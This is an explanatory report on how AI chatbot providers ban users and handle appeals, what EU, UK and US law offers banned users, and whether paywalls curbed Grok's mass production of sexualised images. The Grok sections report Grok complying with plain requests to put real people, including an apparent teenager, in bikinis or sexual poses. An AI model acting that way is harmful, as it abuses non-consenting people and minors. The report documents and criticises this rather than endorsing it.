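OpenAI stated in its 2024 report that a human agent reviewed appeals against terminated accounts. Its later statements are less specific. In April 2026, OpenAI said that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", although an appeal is supposed to consider whether the outcome was wrong. In May it said that it "may reassess" a decision in light of new information from the user, and in June it said that "our team" would review requests. All of these statements are compatible with human review, but OpenAI clearly promised it only in the 2024 report.

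Several users complained on OpenAI's forum in 2026 that their appeals had failed too quickly for anyone to have read them. Their claims are unverified, and outsiders can't see the conversations that led to the bans. In seeyoshirun's *False-Positive Deactivation & Instant Appeal Auto-Rejection Bug*, an Australian subscriber describes using ChatGPT to write erotic fiction whose characters were all 22 or older. OpenAI closed the account under its rules on child sexual abuse material. The subscriber appealed, and the rejection arrived 16 minutes after the email confirming the appeal. A staff member then moved the case to a private support ticket, so the outcome isn't public.

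seeyoshirun calls it mathematically impossible that a person reviewed the account's long history in that time. This is probably true of the whole history, but a reviewer might have read only the passage that triggered the flag, and 16 minutes is long enough for that. It may not be long enough to do it well. Whether a character is an adult can depend on something the author established fifty pages earlier.

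Other users reported even faster rejections. Haruhi968 (2026) describes, in *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident*, a first rejection five days after the account closed and a second within seconds of a new appeal. No person could have read the second appeal in that time. But if OpenAI had already made a final decision, its system may have turned away the repeat request, which would reveal nothing about how OpenAI handled the first. A November complaint quoted by VPNLab is harder to explain this way because the user says even the first appeal failed within minutes.

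In one case, the user Madbaron insisted that no human had looked at the appeal, and an OpenAI staff member replied that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. Neither side published any evidence. People whose appeals succeed have little reason to post on a forum, so these threads can't show how common quick rejections are. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing how long appeals take and what share a person decides.

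The forum complaints show a weakness in how appeals work when OpenAI itself has made a large mistake. On June 5, 2026, the company acknowledged that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", according to the copy of its status notices in Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). OpenAI reported a full recovery in under three hours. In *Account Deactivated*, a separate thread started by rvarella, a staff member confirmed that a known issue had wrongly deactivated some accounts and that OpenAI had since fixed it.

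Madbaron claims that OpenAI restored the accounts of people who waited, while those who had appealed at once and lost remained banned. Staff said that the ban Madbaron describes came a day before the mass error. However, in a reply Madbaron quotes, Support said that OpenAI may have decided the appeal before it had a wider solution. If a rejected appeal can exclude someone from a later correction, users who appeal promptly are worse off than those who do nothing. OpenAI could avoid this by automatically reopening every appeal it rejected during such an incident.

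Users have sometimes blamed a ban on the wrong incident. Haruhi968 linked the ban to a fault on June 25, but quoted a notice about incorrectly suspended accounts that matches the June 5 incident. For June 25, OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) reports only wrongly cancelled subscriptions. The ban may still have been a mistake, but the status notice is not evidence that it was.

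Another wave of complaints began on November 7, 2026, including some from subscribers who pay $200 a month. Some users said they had received no notice, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) in *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026). One user said that OpenAI had closed their account over a supposed link to another banned account, which they denied owning, and had rejected their appeal in about an hour. OpenAI Support told a different user that it couldn't handle appeals on a public forum. That protects users' privacy, but it also means the public discussion contains almost entirely the users' side. As of November 8, OpenAI had not given a general explanation or said how many accounts were affected.

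Many of the accounts in the November complaints may have broken rules unrelated to content. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the groups that seemed worst affected included people who had resold API credit, shared accounts or bought subscriptions through cheaper countries. Other users said they had done none of this. The outlet discusses several possible causes, including a crackdown on resellers and new limits on how many paid accounts can use one device or payment card, but presents them as speculation.

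Some banned users get their accounts back. 机器之心 also describes a security researcher whom OpenAI banned for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works). The researcher lost access for eleven days before OpenAI reviewed the ban, restored the account, apologised and said that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

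## Legal rights to an explanation and a review

The security researcher got the account back through OpenAI's own procedures. A user in the European Union may also have a legal right to an explanation and a review, mainly under the DSA. Legislators wrote that law for services that carry other people's content, such as social networks, web hosts and online shops, and adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. How much it helps a banned chatbot user depends on which part of the product the dispute involves.

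### What the DSA requires, article by article

The text published by the Council of the European Union sorts services into overlapping categories. The broadest is the intermediary service, which transmits or stores information that its users provide. A hosting service, such as a file-storage site, stores this information at the user's request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes the information public at the user's request. An online search engine is an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites.

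Article 14 applies to all of them. A provider's terms must explain in clear and unambiguous language how it restricts users' content, including any use of algorithms and human review. The provider must also enforce its restrictions objectively and proportionately, with due regard for freedom of expression. Microsoft's ban on anything "otherwise disturbing or offensive" seems ambiguous, but Article 14 doesn't create a procedure for users to make that argument to the company.

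Article 16 requires hosting services, including online platforms, to let anyone report content they believe is illegal. If the report includes contact details, the provider must confirm receipt and later explain its decision and how to challenge it. A report that content merely breaks the provider's own rules doesn't trigger these duties.

Article 17 covers the same services and matters most to someone who has just lost an account. If a hosting service suspends or closes an account because the user's content is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the penalty starts. The statement must include the facts and the rule behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and how to seek redress. OpenAI says it "may notify" users of its reasons, which is a weaker commitment than Article 17 requires where it applies.

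The Article 17 duty to give reasons doesn't cover deceptive bulk advertising or users whose contact details the provider lacks. Whether it covers a ban depends on the reason for the ban. Closing an account because its owner connected from an unsupported country isn't obviously a decision about the owner's content, so the duty may not apply. The article's list of penalties also doesn't include warnings that restrict nothing, although OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions in its EU data.

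Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, and most small companies are exempt. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform can't rely on automated tools alone. This should rule out software that rejects a first appeal with nobody involved, but it doesn't clearly require a person to read every appeal in full. The platform must also explain the outcome and tell the user about outside dispute settlement.

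Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform covers the body's fees if the user wins. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the decision isn't binding. The user can go to court at any stage.

Articles 20 and 21 don't mention search engines. Articles 16 and 17 apply to a search engine only if it counts as a hosting service. The DSA leaves that to be decided case by case, based on how the service works, and some legal scholars argue that search engines do count.

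Users of any intermediary service can complain to their national regulator about a breach of the DSA and seek compensation for any loss the breach caused. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve the EU through Irish subsidiaries, so a complaint would probably end up with the Irish regulator. Fines can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to a provider that ignores its duties. But a complaint is a slow and indirect way to recover one account.

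### Which parts of a chatbot the law reaches

The table applies these definitions to ChatGPT. They are interpretations, and a court or regulator could disagree.

| Part of ChatGPT | Likely category | Clear terms (14) | Reports and reasons (16 and 17) | Complaints and outside review (20 and 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private chat | Disputed, possibly hosting | Only if it is an intermediary service | Only if it is hosting | Probably not |
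| Web search | Online search engine | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Shared links | Hosting, perhaps an online platform | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| GPT Store | Online platform | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These rights apply most clearly to the GPT Store, because it publishes custom chatbots made by users. If the novelist publishes a GPT about medieval sieges and OpenAI removes it from the store for breaking the rules, she should be given the reasons, be able to complain for free and be able to take the dispute to an outside body.

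It is less clear how the DSA treats shared links. OpenAI stores the conversation and shows it to anyone who has the link, but the DSA counts information as public only if a potentially unlimited number of people can easily reach it. A link posted on a public web page might meet that test, but a link sent to one editor hardly does. The DSA also exempts minor features that can't work without the main service, such as an online newspaper's comments section, and OpenAI could argue that link sharing is one.

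A private chat is very unlikely to count as an online platform because it isn't public, but it could still be a hosting service. ChatGPT saves the novelist's messages and files so that she can return to them, and the DSA names file storage as an example of hosting. But she mainly wants an answer, and the model writes much of what the service stores. The argument for hosting is stronger for a manuscript she uploaded than for the scene ChatGPT wrote, and it gives little help to someone who only got a refusal.

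A ban is harder to classify because it removes access to private chats, shared links and the GPT Store at once. Article 20 of the DSA covers decisions to close an account, so the novelist could argue that OpenAI runs an online platform and has shut her out of it because of her content. OpenAI could reply that the content was in a private chat. When a company offers several services, the DSA applies only to those within its scope.

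OpenAI's filings give her some support. OpenAI included ChatGPT accounts closed for content violations in its DSA report for 2024. In its report for 2025, it lists the chat interface itself among the services covered and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. This isn't a legal admission, and the word "certain" leaves room for exceptions. But it would be awkward for OpenAI to report a ban as moderation under the DSA and then deny the banned user a DSA complaint.

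EU data protection law may help where the DSA doesn't. It lets people request the personal data a company holds about them and challenge some significant decisions that software makes alone. A copy of the flagged conversation would help someone who received only a vague reason, although the company may withhold some details.

### Outside dispute bodies

Users of social networks can have a platform's decision reviewed by an outside body. In its first report, Appeals Centre Europe (2025) recorded nearly 10,000 disputes from November 2024 to August 2025, of which more than 3,300 were within its scope. It made over 1,500 decisions and overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of them, though that share includes default wins for users when the platform supplied no content. Its average handling time had fallen to a few weeks.

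Five such bodies have together handled tens of thousands of eligible disputes from all 27 member states, according to the DSA Observatory. But Maynard counts only 14,989 disputes submitted against very large platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints those platforms decided. Many users probably don't know the option exists, and Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms keep it a secret.

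A banned chatbot user such as the novelist would also need to find a dispute-settlement body whose certified scope covers her case, and persuade it that her ban came from an online platform. Most of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe concerned Facebook, followed by Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. If OpenAI declined to hand over the conversation, she might win by default, but OpenAI could ignore the decision. She can improve her chances by saving her own copy of the disputed text.

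### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission put ChatGPT in the DSA's strictest tier as a very large online search engine. It designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms the same day (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

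The threshold for designation under the EU's Digital Services Act is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT search had 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*), and its average has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026 (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*). Anthropic said its figure for the six months to October 31, 2025 was "well below" the threshold.

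The extra duties start in January 2027. At least once a year, OpenAI will have to assess the systemic risks of its service, including risks to children, public health, elections and freedom of expression. It must consider how its moderation and the enforcement of its terms affect those risks, and take reasonable measures to reduce them. Independent auditors will check its compliance every year, and OpenAI will have to publish their reports along with its risk assessments, though it can remove confidential information. OpenAI can wait until three months after an audit to publish these documents, so the first ones may not appear until 2028.

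Researchers will also get better access to data. Those vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. They could, for example, request figures on wrongful bans for a study of free expression. Other researchers can use the service's publicly accessible data. OpenAI can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose confidential information or weaken security.

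None of this gives a banned user a new right of appeal. Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, and a search engine doesn't become one by being large. The closest thing to a new benefit for individual users is a short summary of the terms that includes the available remedies. OpenAI must also publish its terms in the official languages of every EU country where it offers the service. The Commission can now also enforce the DSA's general duties against OpenAI, such as the duty to apply its terms proportionately, which might help if regulators find a pattern of wrongful bans.

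OpenAI will also have to publish moderation reports every six months, the same interval as the safety reports it has promised. The moderation reports won't necessarily show the outcomes of appeals. Maynard found that Google Search, which is already in the same legal category as ChatGPT, logged 17.8 million complaints in half a year without disclosing how many succeeded.

### Does the designation cover the chat function?

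The narrow view is that the designation covers only web search. On its DSA page, OpenAI describes its published user numbers as figures for ChatGPT search, meaning its online search features. The DSA defines a search engine by its ability to search websites, and a model that answers from its training isn't searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine also cite as a precedent the Commission's designation of Snapchat for its social networking functions but not its messaging.

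The broader view starts from the Commission's description of ChatGPT as "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine", which Pinsent Masons quotes. Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They also see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of the designated service. Even if the chat function doesn't qualify, they argue, OpenAI should assess how the underlying model selects, ranks and cites its sources.

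Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that a service can be a search engine even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. This argument is convincing when ChatGPT has searched the web, since the DSA allows results "in any format", but it is weaker for conversations without a web search.

It seems better for the risk assessment to cover both search and chat. ChatGPT can search without being asked to, so a user may move between the two without noticing, and an assessment limited to search would miss many of the model's risks. But the Commission hasn't designated chat as a separate service, and a broad risk assessment wouldn't make private chat an online platform.

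### What the EU reports leave out

OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to remove content or provide information under the DSA that year. Totals for complaints and successful appeals belong in separate spreadsheets, not the narrative report. The DSA requires those spreadsheets to show the number of complaints, the decisions, the median time taken to decide and the number of decisions reversed.

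In the spreadsheets, a median time of "0 hours" means that OpenAI usually acted within 30 minutes. For broad categories, the company takes the median of the subcategories' medians without adjusting for the number of cases. Suppose one subcategory has 10,000 cases with a median of 40 hours, and two others have five cases each with a median of one hour. The category's published median would be one hour, even though about half of all cases took at least 40 hours.

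The DSA also requires providers to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In the narrative part of its 2024 report, OpenAI mentioned regular checks on its reviewers and a new classifier that scored 42% better than the old one in an internal test. Neither shows how often the company wrongly flags a user. OpenAI also said it made all its self-initiated moderation decisions that year under its terms, not under the law. A banned user should therefore expect the explanation to cite a contract rule, even if the conduct might also be illegal.

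Anthropic's report covers only "some aspects" of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. The overview doesn't list those aspects, though web search seems to be one, since Anthropic reports blocking web addresses through its search provider. Anthropic says the EU's templates are "not always suitable" for Claude.ai and that it filled them in as far as practicable. Like OpenAI, it puts complaint totals in the templates rather than the overview. The overview therefore doesn't show how many of Anthropic's 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 affected EU users, or how many of those users had a right to complain under the DSA.

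Anthropic's point about the templates is reasonable, because a form designed for posts and listings doesn't suit private conversations. But the overview could easily state which features are in scope. Because it doesn't, a banned Claude user can't tell whether the company accepts any duty to explain its decision.

### A test of OpenAI's reporting form

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested how OpenAI responds to reports from the EU. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes two conversations that CCDH researchers had with GPT-5 on September 16, 2025, using an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. One conversation was about self-harm and suicide, and the other was about eating disorders. The researchers sometimes said the material was for a presentation, which helped when GPT-5 did not readily provide it.

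The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers separately through OpenAI's online form. They then watched the girl's email inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, without saying which report it was answering or what the user could do next.

The test is good evidence that a user could fill in the form properly and get no reply, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the law. Article 16 concerns illegal content, and advice about an extreme diet can be dangerous without being illegal. The article also may not have applied, because the answers came from OpenAI's own model in a private chat. All 20 reports came from one account on one day, and OpenAI may have grouped them or acted on some without replying.

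Brandstätter (2025) noted in *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* that the findings appeared while the Commission was considering ChatGPT's designation. On its current DSA page, OpenAI says it reviews reports under the law and its policies and may remove or restrict content, but it doesn't promise a reply. An automatic receipt with a reference number would take little effort to provide and would at least let users ask about a specific report.

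The DSA also requires a user contact point that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's contact point is an AI chat interface, and the company also lists a North American toll-free number. Whether this meets the requirement depends on how easily a user in Europe can reach a person.

### Britain and the United States

The UK's Online Safety Act focuses more on protecting people from harmful content than on reviewing bans, and it doesn't cover every chatbot. According to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a January 2026 summary by the law firm Katten, a chatbot was exempt if its users couldn't interact with each other, it didn't search multiple websites or databases, and it couldn't generate pornography. ChatGPT doesn't qualify because it can search the web. A simple companion app with no search and no pornography could have been exempt, even if its users formed strong attachments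 to it. Katten expected that more targeted AI legislation might follow.

When users share AI-generated content on a service where people interact, the Act treats it like content a person made. Such a service must accept complaints from users it has banned over content it considers illegal. This right is narrower than the DSA's, which also covers content that only breaks the provider's terms. The Act also has no direct equivalent of the EU's system of certified dispute bodies.

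OpenAI has a separate complaint form for the UK. According to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*, the company aims to review reports, appeals and complaints within 10 business days, though complex reports may take longer. OpenAI says it will follow up on a complaint only if it needs more information or has something to add, so hearing nothing could mean the review is over.

US law offers a banned user much less. The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't oblige a private company to keep a customer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that act in good faith to restrict material they consider objectionable, and courts have often relied on it to dismiss lawsuits over closed social media accounts. How it applies to chatbots is less settled, partly because the provider's own model writes the answers.

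Contract and consumer law may still help, particularly if a provider breaks a specific promise or keeps money for a service it no longer supplies. But providers write their terms to give themselves wide discretion, and some terms require disputes to go to private arbitration. A subscriber with an annual plan may find it easier to get a refund for the unused part of the plan than to get the account back.

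Some US states have tried to create rights closer to those in the DSA. A 2021 Texas law, which trade groups have challenged in court, requires the largest social media platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. The law covers services whose users mainly post content for each other. Private chatbot conversations don't fit that description, so a novelist in Texas would probably still depend on the provider's own appeal form.

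## What paying changes

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a separate appeal route for subscribers or promises them a faster decision. The novelist fills in the same form whether she pays nothing or $200 a month. A consumer subscription generally buys more use, better models and extra features, but doesn't change the content rules. Grok is the main exception. Its maker has sold adult content as a feature, and in January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's account there to paying users. That episode is a useful test of whether charging for a feature reduces its abuse.

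### Free and paid plans compared

The table covers plans for individuals. "Silent" means that the provider's usage rules don't address the point, although its billing or account terms may.

| Provider | Do the written rules differ by plan? | Does the filtering differ? | Treatment after a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, one usage policy | No announced difference, but the plan affects which model answers | Same appeal route for everyone |
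| Anthropic | No, one Usage Policy | Depends on the model and the account's record | Same appeal form; banned users can usually export their data |
| Google | No, one policy for users and one set of guidelines for Gemini | Silent | Silent |
| SpaceXSI | No, one acceptable use policy, though X's own terms apply on X | In January 2026, X limited images from Grok's account to subscribers | Silent |
| Microsoft | No, one code of conduct for Copilot | Silent | Silent on refunds and data |
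| Midjourney | No, one set of guidelines | Silent | Silent |

It is unclear whether Meta treats paying users differently on any of these points.

People under the same rules can still get different answers, because plans come with different models. Most paying ChatGPT users, for instance, use a different version of GPT-6 than free users do. Under the same policy, one model can write a bloody siege scene that another refuses. Refusal rates for each plan would show which group is refused more often, but OpenAI doesn't report them.

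Anthropic's more capable models can have stricter filters. A biologist who chooses Fable may have more questions diverted than a colleague who stays with Opus 5. This makes sense as a safety measure, but it may surprise people who upgrade.

Paying doesn't exempt anyone from moderation. Many of the people who complained in 2025 that ChatGPT had switched models during emotional conversations were subscribers, as were some of the users who lost their accounts in November 2026. A subscription can also create new grounds for suspicion, for example if someone buys it through a country where the price is lower.

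A banned subscriber may also lose money. OpenAI's 2025 terms made payments non-refundable except where the law requires a refund, and Anthropic's ruled out refunds for subscribers whose access it ended over a violation. Consumer law may override such terms. Anyone who subscribed through Apple's or Google's app store should check there that the payments have stopped, since the store handles the billing.

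Losing paid status can itself be a penalty. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, spoke out in January 2026 about sexualised Grok images of herself. Nolan reported in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026) that she says X then removed her verified, paying status without telling her or refunding the $8 monthly fee. X's reasons are unknown, so her account doesn't establish retaliation.

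A novelist with a draft in her chat history cares more about her data than her money. Anthropic's arrangement is better for her because OpenAI's appeal instructions don't offer banned users an export. In the EU, banned users can request a copy of their personal data whether or not they paid, but the request can take weeks. On any plan, it is safest to keep the manuscript somewhere else.

### What businesses and developers can change

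Business plans and API access differ more significantly from consumer plans because they let the customer control some of the moderation. Developers who use Google's or OpenAI's models can decide how strictly their own products filter some kinds of content. A consumer can't get this control by buying a more expensive personal plan.

Some customers can also negotiate how long their data is kept. In 2025, OpenAI stored API requests and answers for up to 30 days by default to monitor for abuse, but approved some customers for "zero data retention", under which it didn't store them. A hospital or law firm has good reasons to want this, but it leaves less evidence if OpenAI later accuses the customer of a violation, and it makes misuse that develops gradually harder to detect.

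Customers with more control also have more responsibility for other people's behaviour, since one user's requests can lead to warnings or restrictions for a whole organisation. Employees have another reason to be cautious, because if the novelist writes her siege on her publisher's account, the publisher may be able to review it, not just OpenAI.

The provider's usage policy still applies to paying users. Companies and professionals who need its restrictions loosened generally have to pass a vetting process, which is separate from buying a plan.

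### Private pictures and "spicy" ones

Pictures on Midjourney's website are public by default, but subscribers to its more expensive plans can use Stealth mode to hide theirs from other users. A novelist might use it to keep illustrations private before publication. Midjourney can still see the hidden pictures, and its ban on nudity and gore still applies to them. But other users can't report pictures they can't see, so moderation of private images depends more on automatic filters.

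In August 2025 SpaceXSI, then called xAI, introduced "Spicy Mode", which let users generate adult material, including full nudity, on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics. The company initially marketed the mode to paying subscribers.

There is a reasonable case for selling legal erotica to adults, and payment may help keep out some younger users. But if the same product accepts photographs, users can ask it to undress real people. A provider can allow nude images of invented people and refuse those requests only if its filters reliably distinguish the two, which Grok's did not.

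### How the Grok case began

Grok has its own account on X, which users could mention in a reply to someone else's photograph to ask for an edit. The account would post the result in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that this made abuse much easier. Making and spreading a fake nude used to involve finding a tool, getting a photograph, generating the picture privately and posting it somewhere. On X, a single reply did all of this, and the person in the photograph could be among the first to see the result.

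Requests for Grok to undress people increased throughout December 2025. On December 28, Grok's account posted an apology for making a sexualised picture of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16. The chatbot wrote the apology, so it isn't much of a corporate admission, and the requests continued. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and interest in the feature surged. Conger and colleagues found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before.

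Most of the people in the photographs had not made the requests to Grok themselves. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the original AI Forensics study, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replied to someone else's post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for an image. In one thread, a teenager had posted her own picture with a harmless request. Other users then asked Grok to put her in a bikini and in an explicitly sexual pose, and Grok complied each time.

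AI Forensics stresses that users got these results with plain, direct requests, which makes this a different kind of failure from the bypasses that specialists find in well-guarded models. Testing the feature with a few obvious prompts would very likely have revealed the problem.

### Counting the images

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual during the surge. Without selecting for content, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that about 8,500 users requested during the same eight days. Google's Gemini model labelled 53% of them as showing people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Bouchaud doesn't claim that the results apply beyond these images, most of which were made before Musk's post.

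The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about three million sexualised images in total. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

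The New York Times used a narrower measure. Its reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately conservative estimate was that 41% of images, or 1.8 million, were sexual images of women.

The table sets these counts beside the later study by Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology.

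| Who counted | Period | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | December 25 – January 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| The New York Times | January 1–7 | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | December 29 – January 8 | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Delft | February 19 – March 27 | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | Requests to sexualise a real person that Grok carried out | About 3% |

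The first three results differ roughly as their definitions would suggest, which makes the general scale believable. But they don't measure abuse, since all three would count a swimwear model who asked for a new bikini. As Space Daily noted, CCDH's report did not say how many images lacked the consent of the person shown. The Delft figure is much lower partly because the researchers looked for an explicit request to sexualise a real person, so the table is not evidence of a fall from 65% to 3%.

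CCDH's estimate for children is less precise than its overall total. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that there were about 23,000 altogether. With so few cases, sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if CCDH judged every age correctly.

### The case for a paywall

On January 9, X limited image generation and editing through Grok's account to paying subscribers. This was supposed to help because far fewer people would have access, and those who did would have given the company their names and payment details, making them easier to identify if they broke the law. Musk had already said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

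The British government called X's decision to limit Grok's image generation to paid users "insulting" to victims. The prime minister's spokesperson said that X had merely turned a tool for creating unlawful images into "a premium service", as Gilmour reported in *X limits Grok AI image generation feature to paid users* (2026). Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He also objected that identifying an offender only helps after the image exists.

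The paywall almost certainly reduced the number of images. Conger and colleagues report a significant drop but give no later count, so its size can only be roughly estimated. Before the change, verified accounts made 22% of the images, according to AI Forensics, and afterwards they made virtually all of them. At the peak, Grok was posting about 490,000 images a day. If verified users had carried on at the same pace and nobody new had subscribed, about 108,000 a day would have remained, which is 78% fewer but still three times the daily average before Musk's post.

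AI Forensics found that the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half in late December to below 10% by January 13–14. It attributes the fall to new safeguards on X, although X had not yet announced its wider restrictions. Safeguards seem more likely to be the cause than the paywall alone, which wouldn't obviously lower the share unless paying users wanted very different pictures from everyone else.

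The two findings can be combined to estimate roughly how much each measure could have contributed. Half of 490,000 is 245,000 pictures of people in minimal attire a day. The paywall would have cut that to about 54,000, and the drop to a 10% share would have cut it further to about 11,000. On these assumptions, the paywall and the filters each reduced the number by about four-fifths. The calculation applies percentages from late December to the January peak and doesn't account for the chance that users were losing interest, so it shows only that both effects were probably large.

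Later data also suggest that Grok was making far fewer images. The Delft researchers collected just over two million public conversations with Grok, and only 2.5% contained an image it had made. In late December, at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok contained a request for one. The two measures differ because a request doesn't always produce an image, but that alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a tenfold gap.

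X could settle the question by publishing daily totals, but it refused the Delft team's late-2025 request for research access to its data under the DSA. The researchers then sampled Grok's public replies using ten of their own accounts, which they acknowledge probably broke X's rules.

### Did identifying users help?

The argument about identity is weaker than the one about volume. More than a fifth of the images came from verified accounts before the paywall, so having payment details on file had not stopped those users. St. Clair said many of the accounts targeting her were verified.

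The Delft study also covers a period when only subscribers were supposed to be able to make images through Grok's account. The researchers still confirmed 1,526 cases in 37 days, or about 41 a day in their sample alone. In 57 of them, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so those may have been consensual. The abuse continued throughout the period, making up a low single-digit percentage of image conversations on most days and more than 6% on one day.

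The confirmed cases came from 839 users, but 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounts produced 20.3%, or roughly 310. These nine should have been the easiest abusers for X to find, because they were posting in public on accounts with payment details attached. Closing their accounts at the start might have prevented a fifth of the confirmed cases. It isn't known whether X penalised any of the nine.

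Identification could therefore have helped, but only if X enforced its rules, and there are reasons to doubt that it did so well enough. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported images on X as non-consensual nudity and saw none removed within three weeks. When the researchers reported images for copyright infringement, X removed them quickly. Some victims of the January surge told Fortune that X did not respond to their reports.

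The British government was right about the principle. X would have been wrong to leave the feature open to everyone while it worked on a better fix, because a large fall in volume is worth having. However, the restriction does little for a woman whose picture a subscriber has altered. A paywall makes sense as an emergency measure against unlawful images for a few days, but a permanent one gives the provider a financial interest in the users it most needs to watch.

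### The gaps that remained

The paywall on X didn't cover the separate Grok app or website. Gilmour reported that people without a subscription could still generate images there for free. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) likewise found that non-subscribers could still edit images and digitally undress people.

In mid-January, X went further and said that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This was a much better measure because it addressed the content itself, but it was incomplete. Naming particular garments in a rule encourages users to try others, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

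The new restriction didn't apply to the app or website, where the material was more extreme. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some showed political figures, and others people who might have been minors. The group passed these to French regulators and to an organisation that handles reports of child abuse material. Researchers can't draw a random sample of private conversations, so they can infer little from this proportion about what most Grok users do, but the conversations do show what kinds of material Grok would produce.

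Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women months after xAI's pledge, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. One video made with Grok Imagine and shared on X showed St. Clair dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes.

### The investigations

Governments moved quickly at first. France opened an investigation on January 2. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on January 12, the same day the British regulator Ofcom opened a case against X. California's attorney general followed two days later. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores.

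Ofcom's case has since narrowed. It originally covered X's duties to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content such as pornography. In an update on October 14, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reported one problem. In certain circumstances, accounts that had not proved their age could still see pornography that X had placed behind an age gate. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it.

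This fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that prompted the investigation. Ofcom nevertheless set aside its assessment of the children's duties once X had made the change. It did not clear X, because it made no finding on whether X had complied with those duties, and it may return to them if new information emerges.

The remaining investigation concerns illegal content, including intimate image abuse and CSAM, so the central question about Grok is still open. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom said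 in October it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

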